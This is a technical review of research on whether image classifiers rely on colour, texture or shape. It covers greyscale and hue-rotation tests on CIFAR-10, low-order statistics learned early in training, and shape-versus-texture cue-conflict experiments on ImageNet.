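Testing on greyscale images can also make a network seem more reliant on colour than it is. A network that has learned to associate grey with trucks or elephants may treat a frog's greyness as evidence for one of those classes. Greyscale pictures also differ from the colour pictures the network was trained on. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) fitted a simple linear classifier to the internal features of a network trained only on colour pictures from CIFAR-10. The classifier correctly identified whether a new picture was in colour or greyscale 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

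### The largest losses are on large images

Singh and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each of six data sets in normal colours, then tested it in all three conditions. The table gives the accuracy in per cent. The last column is the greyscale accuracy as a share of the colour accuracy.

| Data set | Image size | Classes | Colour | Greyscale | Swapped channels | Share kept in greyscale |
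|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 100 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 22.9 | 51% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64×64 | 200 | 40.9 | 19.4 | 15.5 | 47% |
| STL-10 | 96×96 | 10 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 52.5 | 91% |
| Oxford Pets | 224×224 | 37 | 68.6 | 47.8 | 31.8 | 70% |
| CUB (birds) | 224×224 | 200 | 61.4 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 20% |
| Oxford Flowers | 224×224 | 102 | 92.0 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 18% |

(The original table labels the Tiny ImageNet row "STL-10" a second time, evidently by mistake.)

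On CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 narrower classes, the network lost half its accuracy in greyscale. This fits the colour claim. However, the two largest losses were on birds and flowers at 224×224 pixels, the size at which texture is supposed to dominate, so image size does not predict the losses.

The classes are a better explanation. CUB's 200 bird species all have feathers and much the same shape, so colour is one of the few things that differ between them. When the classes are broad, networks rely little on colour, even in large images. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), three ImageNet networks sorted pictures into only 16 categories, and greyscale reduced their accuracy by 4.8% on average, compared with 1.9% for people. Singh and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may matter, but leave this for future work.

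De Rooij's thesis *True Colours* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. De Rooij trained three simple classifiers on the output of one pretrained vision transformer, whose weights stayed fixed, to identify a painting's artist, style or genre (what it depicts). All three used the same collection of 224×224-pixel images, except that the artist classifier left out works by unknown painters. Changing the colours harmed genre classification less than artist or style classification. Reliance on colour can therefore vary with the classification task even when the pretrained network and image size stay the same.

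The effect of removing colour also depends on training. When Singh and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, the flower classifier scored 97.4% in colour and 64.8% in greyscale, a loss of 33 points, compared with 75 without pretraining. On CUB, pretraining hardly changed the loss in points (46 instead of 49), but the classifier kept 40% of its colour accuracy in greyscale, twice the share it kept without pretraining. Architecture made less difference, since two other standard CNNs and a network limited to 9×9-pixel patches showed similar patterns across the data sets.

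One of their variants helps to separate the effect of hue from that of colour contrast. They trained a bird classifier on images with randomly swapped colour channels and other random colour changes, then trained it further on normal colours. It scored 71.5% in normal colours, 69.9% with swapped channels and 45.4% in greyscale. Changing the hues made little difference, but removing colour lowered the score by 26 points. The network may have needed the contrast between, say, a coloured wing bar and the feathers around it, which a swap preserves and greyscale can erase. Or greyscale images may have differed more from its training images than swapped ones did, since its training included swaps. A loss in greyscale therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned that a class has a particular hue.

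### CIFAR-10

Singh and colleagues did not include CIFAR-10, the data set that the colour claim is mainly about. The best evidence on CIFAR-10 comes from *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023), in which Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues designed a network that shares what it learns about shape across hues. For comparison, they trained ordinary ResNets on eight data sets, once in normal colours and once with colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours of the training pictures. They then tested the ResNets on images with the hues rotated by angles from −180° to 180°. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for five of the data sets, with the rotated figures averaged over all angles.

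| Data set | Original hues | Rotated hues | Original hues, trained with jitter | Rotated hues, trained with jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3 | 47.0 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
| STL-10 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet | 69.7 | 54.7 | 69.4 | 67.1 |
| Oxford Flowers | 66.8 | 13.4 | 68.8 | 68.4 |

Of the eight data sets, accuracy fell least on CIFAR-10, by 8.4 points, compared with 15.0 on ImageNet. This is the opposite of what the colour claim predicts. However, errors grew proportionally more on CIFAR-10, because the network made few there to begin with. Its error rate more than doubled on CIFAR-10, from 6.3% to 14.7%, while on ImageNet it rose by half, from 30.3% to 45.3%. The averages also include small rotations that barely change a picture, so the loss of accuracy at large angles must be greater. Still, if the network recognised CIFAR-10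 classes mainly by hue, its accuracy should have fallen much closer to the 10% expected from guessing.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size and number of training pictures, and Lengyel and colleagues used the same type of network for both, but the loss on CIFAR-100 was nearly three times as large. Resolution can't explain that difference, so it must come from CIFAR-100's narrower classes or from its having only 500 training pictures per class instead of 5,000. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, and its images are three times as wide. The resolution claim predicts less reliance on colour there, but the loss was about twice as large as on CIFAR-10. This comparison is weaker, because STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training pictures and Lengyel and colleagues used a different network and training recipe for it.

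The results with colour jitter indicate how much hue adds to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with jitter was almost unaffected by hue rotation, and it was only 0.7 points less accurate on normal pictures than the network trained without jitter. On flowers, a network trained with jitter hardly used hue, yet it was slightly more accurate than one that lost 53 points when the hues changed. Jitter also gives a network more varied pictures to learn from, so these results may understate how much hue adds.

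Wang and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on colour pictures from CIFAR-10 and another only on greyscale ones. On colour test pictures, the colour-trained network scored 95.1% and the greyscale-trained network scored 93.0%. The greyscale-trained network would probably have done at least as well on greyscale test pictures, so 2.1 points is a reasonable upper estimate of how much colour adds to this network's accuracy.

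None of these studies tested a network in full greyscale after training it on CIFAR-10 in colour. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) come close in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*. They lowered the saturation of the test pictures by 0.5, on a scale where a fully vivid colour has a saturation of 1, and an ordinary ResNet then misclassified 11.7% of them. The paler colours therefore raised its error rate by at most 11.7 percentage points, and by that much only if it made no mistakes on the original pictures. The error rate on CIFAR-100 was again far higher, at 47.6%.

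Lengyel and colleagues also tested a network whose first layer is built to ignore colour changes caused by lighting. It scored 75.3% on CIFAR-10, 18 points below the ordinary network, but was only 4 points below it on ImageNet. The larger drop on CIFAR-10 isn't good evidence that classifiers depend much more on colour in small images, because the jitter-trained network ignored hue just as well and still scored 93%. The special layer must therefore remove something else that CIFAR-10 networks need, possibly fine detail, which is already limited in a 32×32 image.

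The CIFAR-10 figures suggest that colour helps but is not the main class feature. Networks keep most of their accuracy when the hues are wrong, and nearly all of it when they are trained without colour. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only a few networks and no study used every condition on the same one. A fair test of preference would also need to give each frog the typical colours of a ship. Rotating the hues doesn't do this, because a purple frog doesn't have the colours of any other class.

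None of these interventions removes brightness, either. A network that recognises airplanes by a pale upper half, which could reasonably be called a simple colour pattern, would still work under all of them. Yang and colleagues darkened the pictures, which raised the error on CIFAR-10 to 36.8%. But they lowered the brightness of every pixel by half of the full range, which turns many pixels black and so destroys shape and texture too.

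### Networks that see only colour

The opposite approach keeps the colour and removes everything else, to test whether colour alone is enough to classify an image. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, cut the main object out of each picture and made three versions of it. The shape version shows the object's outline and estimated depth. The texture version joins four greyscale patches from inside the object. For the colour version, they split the picture into waves of different widths and directions, then shifted the waves at random without changing their strength, which produced a cloudy image in roughly the original colours. They trained a separate ResNet-18 on each version.

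They chose three small groups of ImageNet classes in which they expected shape, texture or colour to matter most. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Group of classes | Number of classes | Whole object | Shape only | Texture only | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for shape | 12 | 97 | 90 | 84 | 71 |
| Chosen for texture | 14 | 96 | 64 | 81 | 65 |
| Chosen for colour | 17 | 95 | 70 | 73 | 82 |

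All three networks did far better than guessing (6% to 8%) in every group. Each of the three features can evidently be enough on its own to classify many of the same pictures.

The colour versions also contain texture statistics, under the definition used here, because the strengths of the waves show whether a surface varies coarsely or finely and in which direction its stripes run. People who saw the same cloudy images got only 17%, 11% and 47% right in the three groups, so the network may have used information that people can't see. Ge and colleagues also tried colour histograms, which record only how much of each colour a picture contains, and report that these worked less well.

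Ge and colleagues then trained a small final network on the combined output of the three networks. To measure how much colour contributed to an answer, they multiplied each number from the colour network by the rate at which the class probability changed with that number, and added up the products. On the CUB birds, colour contributed 58% and shape and texture 21% each. On iLab-20M, a collection of vehicle pictures, the shares were almost equal, at 35% for shape, 32% for texture and 33% for colour.

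These figures are shares of influence within a network that the researchers assembled from three parts, so an ordinary network wouldn't necessarily lose 58% of its accuracy without colour. The colour share may also include some texture, for the reason above. But the result for birds agrees with the greyscale test by Singh and colleagues, in which an ordinary network lost 80% of its accuracy on the same data set. Two different methods show a strong dependence on colour in large images. Low resolution can't explain the dependence in these images, so it must come from the classes or the training.

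Carter and colleagues came closest to testing colour alone on small images when they trained networks on random CIFAR-10 pixels, but those pixels also carried information about brightness and position. Training a classifier only on each image's colour histogram, or only on its average colour, would show how well it can classify images by colour alone.

It would also help to know what the CIFAR-10 networks use when the hues are wrong. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes a suitable sequence of tests for ImageNet pictures, which first rotates the hues, then removes all colour, and finally removes texture as well, leaving line drawings and silhouettes. Running the last test on CIFAR-10 would help show how much of the accuracy that remains without colour comes from shape and how much from texture.

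## Colour statistics early in training on small images

Trained CIFAR-10 networks keep most of their accuracy when the hues are wrong, but they may have depended on colour much more earlier in training. Training starts from random weights, and each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes them slightly, using a small batch of pictures, typically 128. In the first steps, networks seem to classify pictures by the simplest statistics of their pixels, which include the typical colours of each class. Later they use more complicated relations among pixels. Researchers call this tendency the distributional simplicity bias.

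### Means, covariances and higher orders

The low-order statistics of a class are the mean of every pixel value and the covariance of every pair of pixel values. On CIFAR-10, each class has 3,072 means, one for each of the three colour values at each position. Together they form the average picture of the class, which is a blur of colours. If most ship photographs show sky and water, the average ship picture is bluish. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) remark in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that both birds and ships in CIFAR-10 typically have a blue background. The means are close to the single-colour pattern of the hue reading because they record which colours go with a class and roughly where.

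A covariance measures whether two pixel values tend to rise above their averages together. Suppose a class consists of vertical stripes, each two pixels wide, that alternate between brightness 180 and 60 and start at a random position in each picture. The mean is 120 everywhere, so the average picture is plain grey. But pixels four columns apart always match, which gives a covariance of 60 × 60 = 3,600, and pixels two columns apart always have opposite brightness, which gives −3,600. The covariances therefore contain the spacing and direction of the stripes, which are part of the texture.

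Outlines and object parts depend on relations among three or more pixels. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, illustrate this by splitting pictures into waves, each with a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase). In images whose statistics are the same everywhere, the amplitudes determine the covariances, and the phases affect only higher-order statistics. An edge appears where many waves line up, and covariances don't measure this alignment. When they combined the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph, the result looked like a noisy picture of the bird.

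This division into colour, texture and shape is only approximate:

- Low-order statistics can contain shape when objects always sit in the same place. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, generated artificial pictures from the means and covariances of each class. Those based on MNIST, a set of centred handwritten digits, were clearly legible, while those based on CIFAR-10 looked nothing like their classes.
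- Covariances contain colour as well as texture. If half the cars in a class are red and half are blue, the average car is purple, and it takes the covariance between red and blue values to show that single cars are one or the other.
- Covariances miss part of texture. According to *Textures vs Non-Textures*, people tend to see a picture as a texture if a certain set of statistics is enough to synthesise a convincing copy. The set includes correlations between the strengths of patterns at different orientations and scales, which pixel covariances don't capture.

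### Training on simplified copies of CIFAR-10

Refinetti and colleagues first worked out what happens in a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. While the weights are small, the neuron gives nearly the same output for every picture. Each training step then amounts to adding pictures of one class to the weights and subtracting pictures of the other, so the weights approach a simple pattern:

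weights ∝ average picture of class A − average picture of class B

Suppose a pixel near the top has average red, green and blue values of (120, 140, 160) in ship pictures and (115, 110, 90) in frog pictures. Early in training, a neuron that separates ships from frogs has weights for this pixel proportional to the difference, (5, 30, 70), so its output depends mostly on the pixel's blue value. As training continues, the covariances also affect the weights, and the neuron gives less weight to whatever varies a lot within each class, such as overall brightness. In the example that Refinetti and colleagues analysed, higher-order statistics had an effect only after the covariances did.

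The derivation doesn't carry over even to two-layer networks, so they studied larger networks experimentally. They made or borrowed three simplified copies of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on each copy and on the real data, starting from the same weights each time. They then tested all four networks on real CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Copy | How the pictures are made | What they share with the real classes | Training steps with matching accuracy |
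|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Random draws | Means and covariances only | About 50 |
| WGAN | Ten image generators, each trained on one class | Means, covariances and some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| CIFAR-5m | A stronger image generator, with labels from another network | A closer match to the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

Fifty steps cover 6,400 pictures, about an eighth of the training set, and 2,000 steps cover the whole set about five times. The full training run covered it 200 times.

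The Gaussian pictures are coloured noise without outlines or parts. For the first 50 steps, a network trained on them recognised real photographs as well as one trained on real photographs, so the outlines and parts in the real pictures had evidently not yet helped. Refinetti and colleagues also sampled the three colour channels separately. This preserves the average colours of a class but apparently loses the relations between channels, such as the one that separates red cars from blue cars. Those relations can't have mattered much in the first 50 steps either. One weakness of the method is that it compares only accuracies, and two networks may be equally accurate for different reasons.

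The order was the same in a two-layer network, a small early CNN called LeNet, a 121-layer CNN and a vision transformer. The random starting weights could still have caused it. A sum of many randomly weighted pixels behaves much like a Gaussian variable, which the mean and covariance describe completely, so an untrained network may be insensitive to other statistics of the images. Refinetti and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. It learned CIFAR-10 faster and reached a higher accuracy, but it went through the same stages. So a network that presumably already had detectors for textures and object parts still began with the low-order statistics of the new classes. The check is incomplete because the network needed a new, untrained final layer for the ten new classes.

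CIFAR-100 gave a less clear result. The two-layer network and LeNet again matched their Gaussian-trained counterparts at first, but in deeper networks the accuracies diverged very early. Deep networks may depend on higher-order statistics sooner when the classes are narrow. The Gaussian copy may also have been poor, since 500 pictures per class are too few to estimate the covariances of 1,024 positions reliably. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 lost far more accuracy under hue rotation than those trained on CIFAR-10, so if the early separation is real, the early stage of training poorly predicts how the finished network behaves.

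### Giving one class the statistics of another

Belrose and colleagues did the reverse, training networks on real pictures and testing them throughout training on edited or artificial ones. This shows more directly what the networks respond to. They reasoned that if a network uses only low-order statistics, "grafting" those of class B onto pictures of class A should make it answer B, and "deleting" everything except the low-order statistics should not hurt its performance. This report calls the first a test of preference and the second a test of sufficiency.

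Their simpler grafting method is quantile normalisation, which treats every colour value at every position separately. Suppose the red value at the centre of a dog picture is 150, and 80% of dog pictures have a lower value there. The value is then at the 80th percentile among dogs. If the 80th percentile among goldfish pictures at the same position is 215, the method replaces 150 with 215. The general rule is:

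new value = the value that has the same percentile among goldfish as the old value has among dogs

A pixel that is bright for a dog picture becomes bright for a goldfish picture, so the arrangement of light and dark is largely preserved. When Belrose and colleagues gave an ImageNet photograph of a Pekinese the statistics of the goldfish class, the fur turned reddish and the grass a slightly darker green, but the picture still clearly showed a dog. Changing the statistics this way comes close to the test of preference that hue rotation can't provide.

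The other method, Gaussian optimal transport, also changes the covariances:

new picture = A × (old picture − average dog) + average frog

A is a matrix computed from the covariances of the two classes. It gives the dog pictures the means and covariances of the frog pictures while changing the dog pictures as little as possible on average. For a single pixel value, A is the frog standard deviation divided by the dog standard deviation. If the value has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 among dogs, and a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 40 among frogs, then 110 becomes 2 × (110 − 100) + 150 = 170. For a whole CIFAR-10 picture, A has 3,072 × 3,072 entries.

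For the deletion test, Belrose and colleagues generated images that were as random as possible apart from the chosen statistics. In the first-order version, they drew each pixel value independently from the values found at that position in the class, which produced speckle in the class's typical colours. The second-order version also preserved the covariances between pixel values, and a variant restricted every value to the range that real pixels can have.

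They trained a recent CNN (ConvNeXt V2) and a recent transformer (Swin V2) in several sizes for 65,536 steps, or about 168 passes through CIFAR-10. A network that ignored the grafted statistics would recognise the original class, so it would choose the grafted class much less often than the 10% expected from guessing. Early in training, every network chose the grafted class well above 10% of the time. With quantile normalisation, the effect lasted from roughly 16 to 4,096 steps and peaked at 512. With the covariances grafted as well, ConvNeXt gave the grafted class to over 40% of pictures after 1,024 steps, less than three passes through the data. A network at that stage still misclassifies many ordinary pictures, so 40% is a large effect.

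Later in training, accuracy on the grafted and artificial pictures fell, often to below 10%. Network size made very little difference. Belrose and colleagues also trained another CNN, RegNet-Y, using plain SGD and momentum to check that the results didn't depend on the optimiser.

The peaks come much later than the 50 steps in Refinetti and colleagues' experiment, but the two results are compatible. The Gaussian-trained network falls behind as soon as higher-order statistics help, but a network can keep relying more on low-order statistics for some time afterwards. The training recipes also differ. Belrose and colleagues gradually increased the size of the weight changes over the first 2,000 steps, so their networks learned more slowly at the start.

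In the deletion test, accuracy peaked early on the first-order speckle, and later and higher on the second-order pictures. On some data sets, a few networks classified the speckle more accurately than real photographs early in training. This is probably because the speckle's pixels are independent, which makes the colour of a class unusually easy to detect. If two classes differ by 10 in their mean blue value and single pixels have a standard deviation of 50, the average of 1,024 independent pixels has a standard deviation of only 50 / 32 ≈ 1.6, so the difference of 10 stands out. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels vary together, so the average colour varies more from image to image. A photograph of a ship under a grey sky, for example, may contain hardly any blue.

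Belrose and colleagues ran their tests on five data sets. On two of them, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the networks' dependence on low-order statistics declined little late in training, probably because means and covariances are enough to produce realistic pictures of these classes. Since both sets are greyscale, this lasting dependence is on shape rather than colour.

SVHN contains 32×32 colour photographs of house numbers. No network ever did better than guessing on SVHN's first-order speckle. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the colours, fonts and backgrounds vary so much that average colours are a poor guide to which digit a picture shows. Small images therefore lead to colour features only if the classes also differ in colour.

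Belrose and colleagues built the CIFARNet data set for these experiments. It has 200,000 photographs from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, resized to 64×64 pixels and grouped into ten broad classes chosen to match those of CIFAR-10. The results resembled those on CIFAR-10, but accuracy on the second-order pictures peaked somewhat lower. Belrose and colleagues suggest that networks may learn higher-order statistics sooner when pictures have more pixels. That would fit with colour mattering less in larger pictures, but CIFARNet also has four times as many training pictures per class as CIFAR-10, so resolution may not be the cause.

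On CIFAR-10, the idea that classifiers learn classes as colour patterns describes networks fairly well early in training but badly at the end. Early on, networks classify speckle in a class's colours with better-than-chance accuracy, and when an image has the colours of one class and the shape of another, they often choose the class that matches the colours. By the end of training, giving an image another class's colours no longer changes the network's answer to that class.

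### Colour changes in the training recipe

The decline late in training could partly be an effect of RandAugment, which Belrose and colleagues used to train their networks. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method, which alters each training picture at random, picking from 14 operations with equal probability. Seven change brightness or colour across the picture: auto-contrast, equalise, solarise, colour, posterise, contrast and brightness. The others rotate, shear, shift or sharpen the picture, or leave it unchanged.

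Some of the colour changes can be drastic. According to *SelfMatch* (2021), the colour operation turns a picture black and white at its lowest setting, and solarise inverts every colour value above a threshold. With a threshold of 150, solarising a sky-blue pixel with the values (120, 180, 230) gives (120, 75, 25), which is brown. Belrose and colleagues don't give their settings, but PyTorch's widely used version of *RandAugment* applies two operations per picture by default. At least one of the seven would then apply to 75% of training pictures (1 − 0.5²), though often too mildly to matter.

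Implementations also differ. According to *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026), the code linked from the original paper has 16 operations, and because of a mistake, its contrast operation tends to brighten or darken the picture instead.

Colour jitter made Lengyel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks almost insensitive to hue rotation, and RandAugment probably has a similar but weaker effect. So a network trained without RandAugment might classify images by their grafted colours for longer, perhaps to the end of training.

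The early stage doesn't depend on this recipe, though. Refinetti and colleagues only cropped and flipped their training pictures, which leaves the colours unchanged, and they also found that networks learn low-order statistics first. The accuracies in their experiment separated after about 50 steps, so networks start to use higher-order statistics even without colour changes. That doesn't show how strongly such a network is still biased towards colour at the end of training. Repeating the grafting test with only crops and flips would answer this, and it would take little compute at 32×32 pixels.

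### Learning without average colours

In a follow-up, *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) removed the low-order statistical differences between classes before training. One method, LEACE, edits the pictures as little as possible so that every class has the same average picture, and then no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. Another adjusts the pictures step by step until the classes' covariances are nearly equal too. People can still easily recognise what these pictures show.

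To measure how hard the edited data were to learn, Quirke and Belrose trained networks on increasingly large parts of the data and added up their losses on held-out pictures. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, after they scaled every pixel value to the same mean and spread across the data set. Higher numbers mean the data were harder to learn.

| Network | Unedited pictures | Equal means | Nearly equal means and covariances |
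|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fully connected network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 10.02 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.71 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.37 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.29 |

Quirke and Belrose describe the effect of equal means as roughly the same for all architectures, but in these figures it ranges from 19% for the simple network to 2% for ConvNeXt. The ConvNeXt difference is no larger than the variation between training runs. A modern CNN can apparently learn CIFAR-10 almost as easily when every class has the same average colour, so it doesn't seem to need the features it learns first. This agrees with the small loss that Wang and colleagues found when they trained in greyscale. However, equal means don't remove every colour cue, because a class that is sometimes red and sometimes blue still differs from one that is always purple.

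A third method makes the means and covariances exactly equal, but it gave misleading results. It transforms each class differently, which leaves information about the label in the higher-order statistics. After about 16 passes through the data, the ConvNeXt and Swin networks learned to use this information and ended with a lower loss than on unedited pictures.

### Whether colour or simplicity comes first

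Networks learn in the same order without colour. The two-layer network in Refinetti and colleagues' study received only greyscale pictures. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a network to remove noise from greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. For about the first 1,000 steps, it did equally well on real pictures and on Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. It then became better on the real ones. A denoiser isn't a classifier, but the result suggests that the bias isn't towards colour as such. In a greyscale picture, the corresponding early feature would be a pale upper half or a dark centre. Colour comes first on CIFAR-10 because much of the difference between its classes' average pictures is probably in colour.

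The position paper *Position* (2026) raises another possible explanation of the order, which is that networks may first learn the most frequent patterns in the training data, and these tend to be low-order. For example, blue backgrounds appear in a large share of ship photographs, while hulls differ in size, angle and type. The two explanations predict much the same thing on ordinary photographs, but training sets with planted features can distinguish between them because the experimenter controls how often each feature appears.

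Nobody has run the full grafting test on 224×224-pixel images. The covariance matrix for one class would have 150,528 × 150,528 entries and take up about 90 gigabytes at standard precision, and the thousand or so photographs in an ImageNet class are far too few to estimate it. Quantile normalisation needs no covariances, so it would be practical at that size and could show whether ImageNet networks also go through an early colour stage, but Belrose and colleagues did not go above 64×64.

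Ricci and colleagues avoided the large table by working with amplitudes and phases. They trained a small network to tell cotton from lace on 16×16 patches, then swapped the phases between the two classes in the test pictures. At first the swap made little difference, so the network was using amplitudes alone. Later it did worse on the swapped pictures, because it had begun to use the phases as well.

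They also trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes. When they set all amplitudes to the same value, learning started later. When they gave every training picture the average amplitudes instead, learning sped up, even though the amplitudes then carried no information about the class. Natural amplitudes therefore help a network to learn from phases, but the ImageNet experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary network uses amplitudes or phases first. The cotton and lace experiment shows that a network learns even textures in stages, first covariances and then finer structure. A fully trained ImageNet network that prefers texture may therefore not necessarily prefer low-order statistics.

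## Setting texture against shape on ImageNet

The main evidence that ImageNet networks prefer texture comes from pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Geirhos and colleagues used these pictures because simpler tests were hard to interpret.

### Tests without a conflict

The simpler tests used 160 colour photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 broad classes such as cat, bottle and airplane. They also used greyscale, black silhouette and line-drawn edge versions of these photographs, and 48 pictures that showed only texture, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles. Groups of five or ten people and four ImageNet-trained CNNs (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) classified the pictures.

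People and networks recognised almost all the photographs and did as well in greyscale as in colour, so colour mattered little for these 16 classes. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on the edge drawings. The networks recognised almost all the texture pictures.

The result for texture is weaker evidence than it seems, because Geirhos and colleagues kept only photographs and texture pictures that all four networks classified correctly. The networks may have done poorly on silhouettes and edges because they needed the missing texture, or because the drawings differed too much from the photographs in their training data. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this problem and designed the conflict pictures to look more like natural images.

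### A cat with elephant skin

They made the conflict pictures with style transfer, a method by Gatys, Ecker and Bethge that gives one picture the texture of another. To make a cat with elephant skin, the method passes a photograph of a cat and a picture of elephant skin through a trained CNN. It uses the grids that the CNN's layers compute for the cat as they are, positions included. For the elephant skin, it uses only how strongly each pair of patterns occurs together over the whole picture:

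joint strength of patterns A and B = sum over all positions of (strength of A × strength of B)

Suppose A has strengths of 3, 0, 3 and 0 at four positions, and B has strengths 2, 0, 1 and 0. Their joint strength is 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 9. Shuffling the four positions doesn't change this sum, so joint strengths describe texture in the sense used here. The method then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its grids resemble the cat's and its joint strengths resemble those of the elephant skin.

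The table shows the three most probable classes according to ResNet-50 for both source pictures and for the combination.

| Picture | Most probable | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant skin | Indian elephant, 81.4% | indri, 10.3% | black swan, 8.2% |
| Cat | tabby cat, 71.1% | grey fox, 17.3% | Siamese cat, 3.3% |
| Cat with elephant skin | Indian elephant, 63.9% | indri, 26.4% | black swan, 9.6% |

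The classifier's top three classes for the combined picture were the same, and in the same order, as for the skin alone. The cat's shape lowered the probability of "Indian elephant", but most of the lost probability went to the indri, a kind of lemur. The other 997 classes, including every kind of cat, together received about 0.1%.

### The shape-bias score

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such pictures, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class. When they calculated the score, they left out the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same class. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of the 16 classes. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

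The score, called shape bias, ignores answers that match neither feature:

shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

A ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained assigned 11.7% of the conflict pictures to their shape class, 48.4% to their texture class, and the other 39.9% to neither. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%.

In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Style transfer normally uses texture statistics from a VGG network, which may partly explain why VGG-16 was the most biased towards texture. A 101-layer ResNet trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, was also biased towards texture, so the bias isn't limited to networks trained on ImageNet.

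The networks' bias towards texture was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues instead made the pictures by cutting textures to the outline of an object and placing them on a white background. They consider this version harder to interpret because it separates shape from texture less clearly.

Shape bias is a ratio, so it also doesn't show how often a network recognises either feature. As Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, a network that gets the shape right in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. They also found that the balance between shape and texture answers depends on which classes are allowed. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose from all their classes, they gave the shape class for an average of 4% of conflict pictures and the texture class for 21%. With only a preselected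 set of classes allowed, the figures were 20% and 30%. Texture answers therefore outnumbered shape answers by about 5 to 1 with the full list and 3 to 2 with the shorter one.

The comparison with people has a weakness too. Kim and colleagues measured how well people agreed about what the conflict pictures showed, on a scale from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (complete agreement). Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. People may therefore have chosen shape partly because they couldn't tell what many of the textures were.

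Kim and colleagues built an alternative test from pictures that show either shape or texture. They chose ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as "hourglass", and ten with a distinctive texture, such as "brain coral". An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 49% on this test, against 77% on the conflict pictures. The lower figure doesn't refute the original finding. Because the pictures don't set shape against texture, the test comes closer to measuring whether either cue is enough by itself than which one the network prefers. The result also depends on the chosen classes. Kim and colleagues also count local shape as shape, while the texture claim is only that texture matters more than global shape.

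### Recognising photographs from small patches

A network could prefer texture because texture is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested a related idea in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. Their network, BagNet, treats each photograph only as a collection of small patches. It is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3×3 kernels replaced by 1×1 kernels, which don't combine neighbouring positions, so each number in the final grids depends on a patch of only 9×9, 17×17 or 33×33 pixels. BagNet scores each patch for all 1,000 classes and averages the scores.

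The average does not depend on where the patches are. Brendel and Bethge remark that for such a network, a picture of five loose wheels contains more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the correct class is among the five that a network scores highest. Guessing would achieve 0.5%. BagNet reached 80.5% with 17×17 patches, about the same as AlexNet, and 87.6% with 33×33 patches. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% for 9×9 patches and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Local features alone are evidently enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, at least when a network has to learn from such features.

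It is less clear whether these local features are textures. A 33×33 patch has 1,089 pixels, slightly more than a whole CIFAR-10 image (1,024), which is enough to show a complete frog or ship. On ImageNet, the patch covers only about 2% of the photograph, but it can still show an entire eye or beak in some detail. BagNet therefore can't use the arrangement of distant parts, but it can use the shape of anything that fits inside one patch.

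The highest-scoring patches suggest that the classifier uses local shapes. Flamingos were recognisable by their beaks, book jackets by the lettering on the cover, and bridegrooms by the place where the suit meets the neck. For the tench, a large fish, the best patches often showed the fingers of the person holding it. These features are mostly shapes, and some are in the object's surroundings. Other patches, such as those showing typewriter keys, fit the texture account better because the keys are small shapes that repeat.

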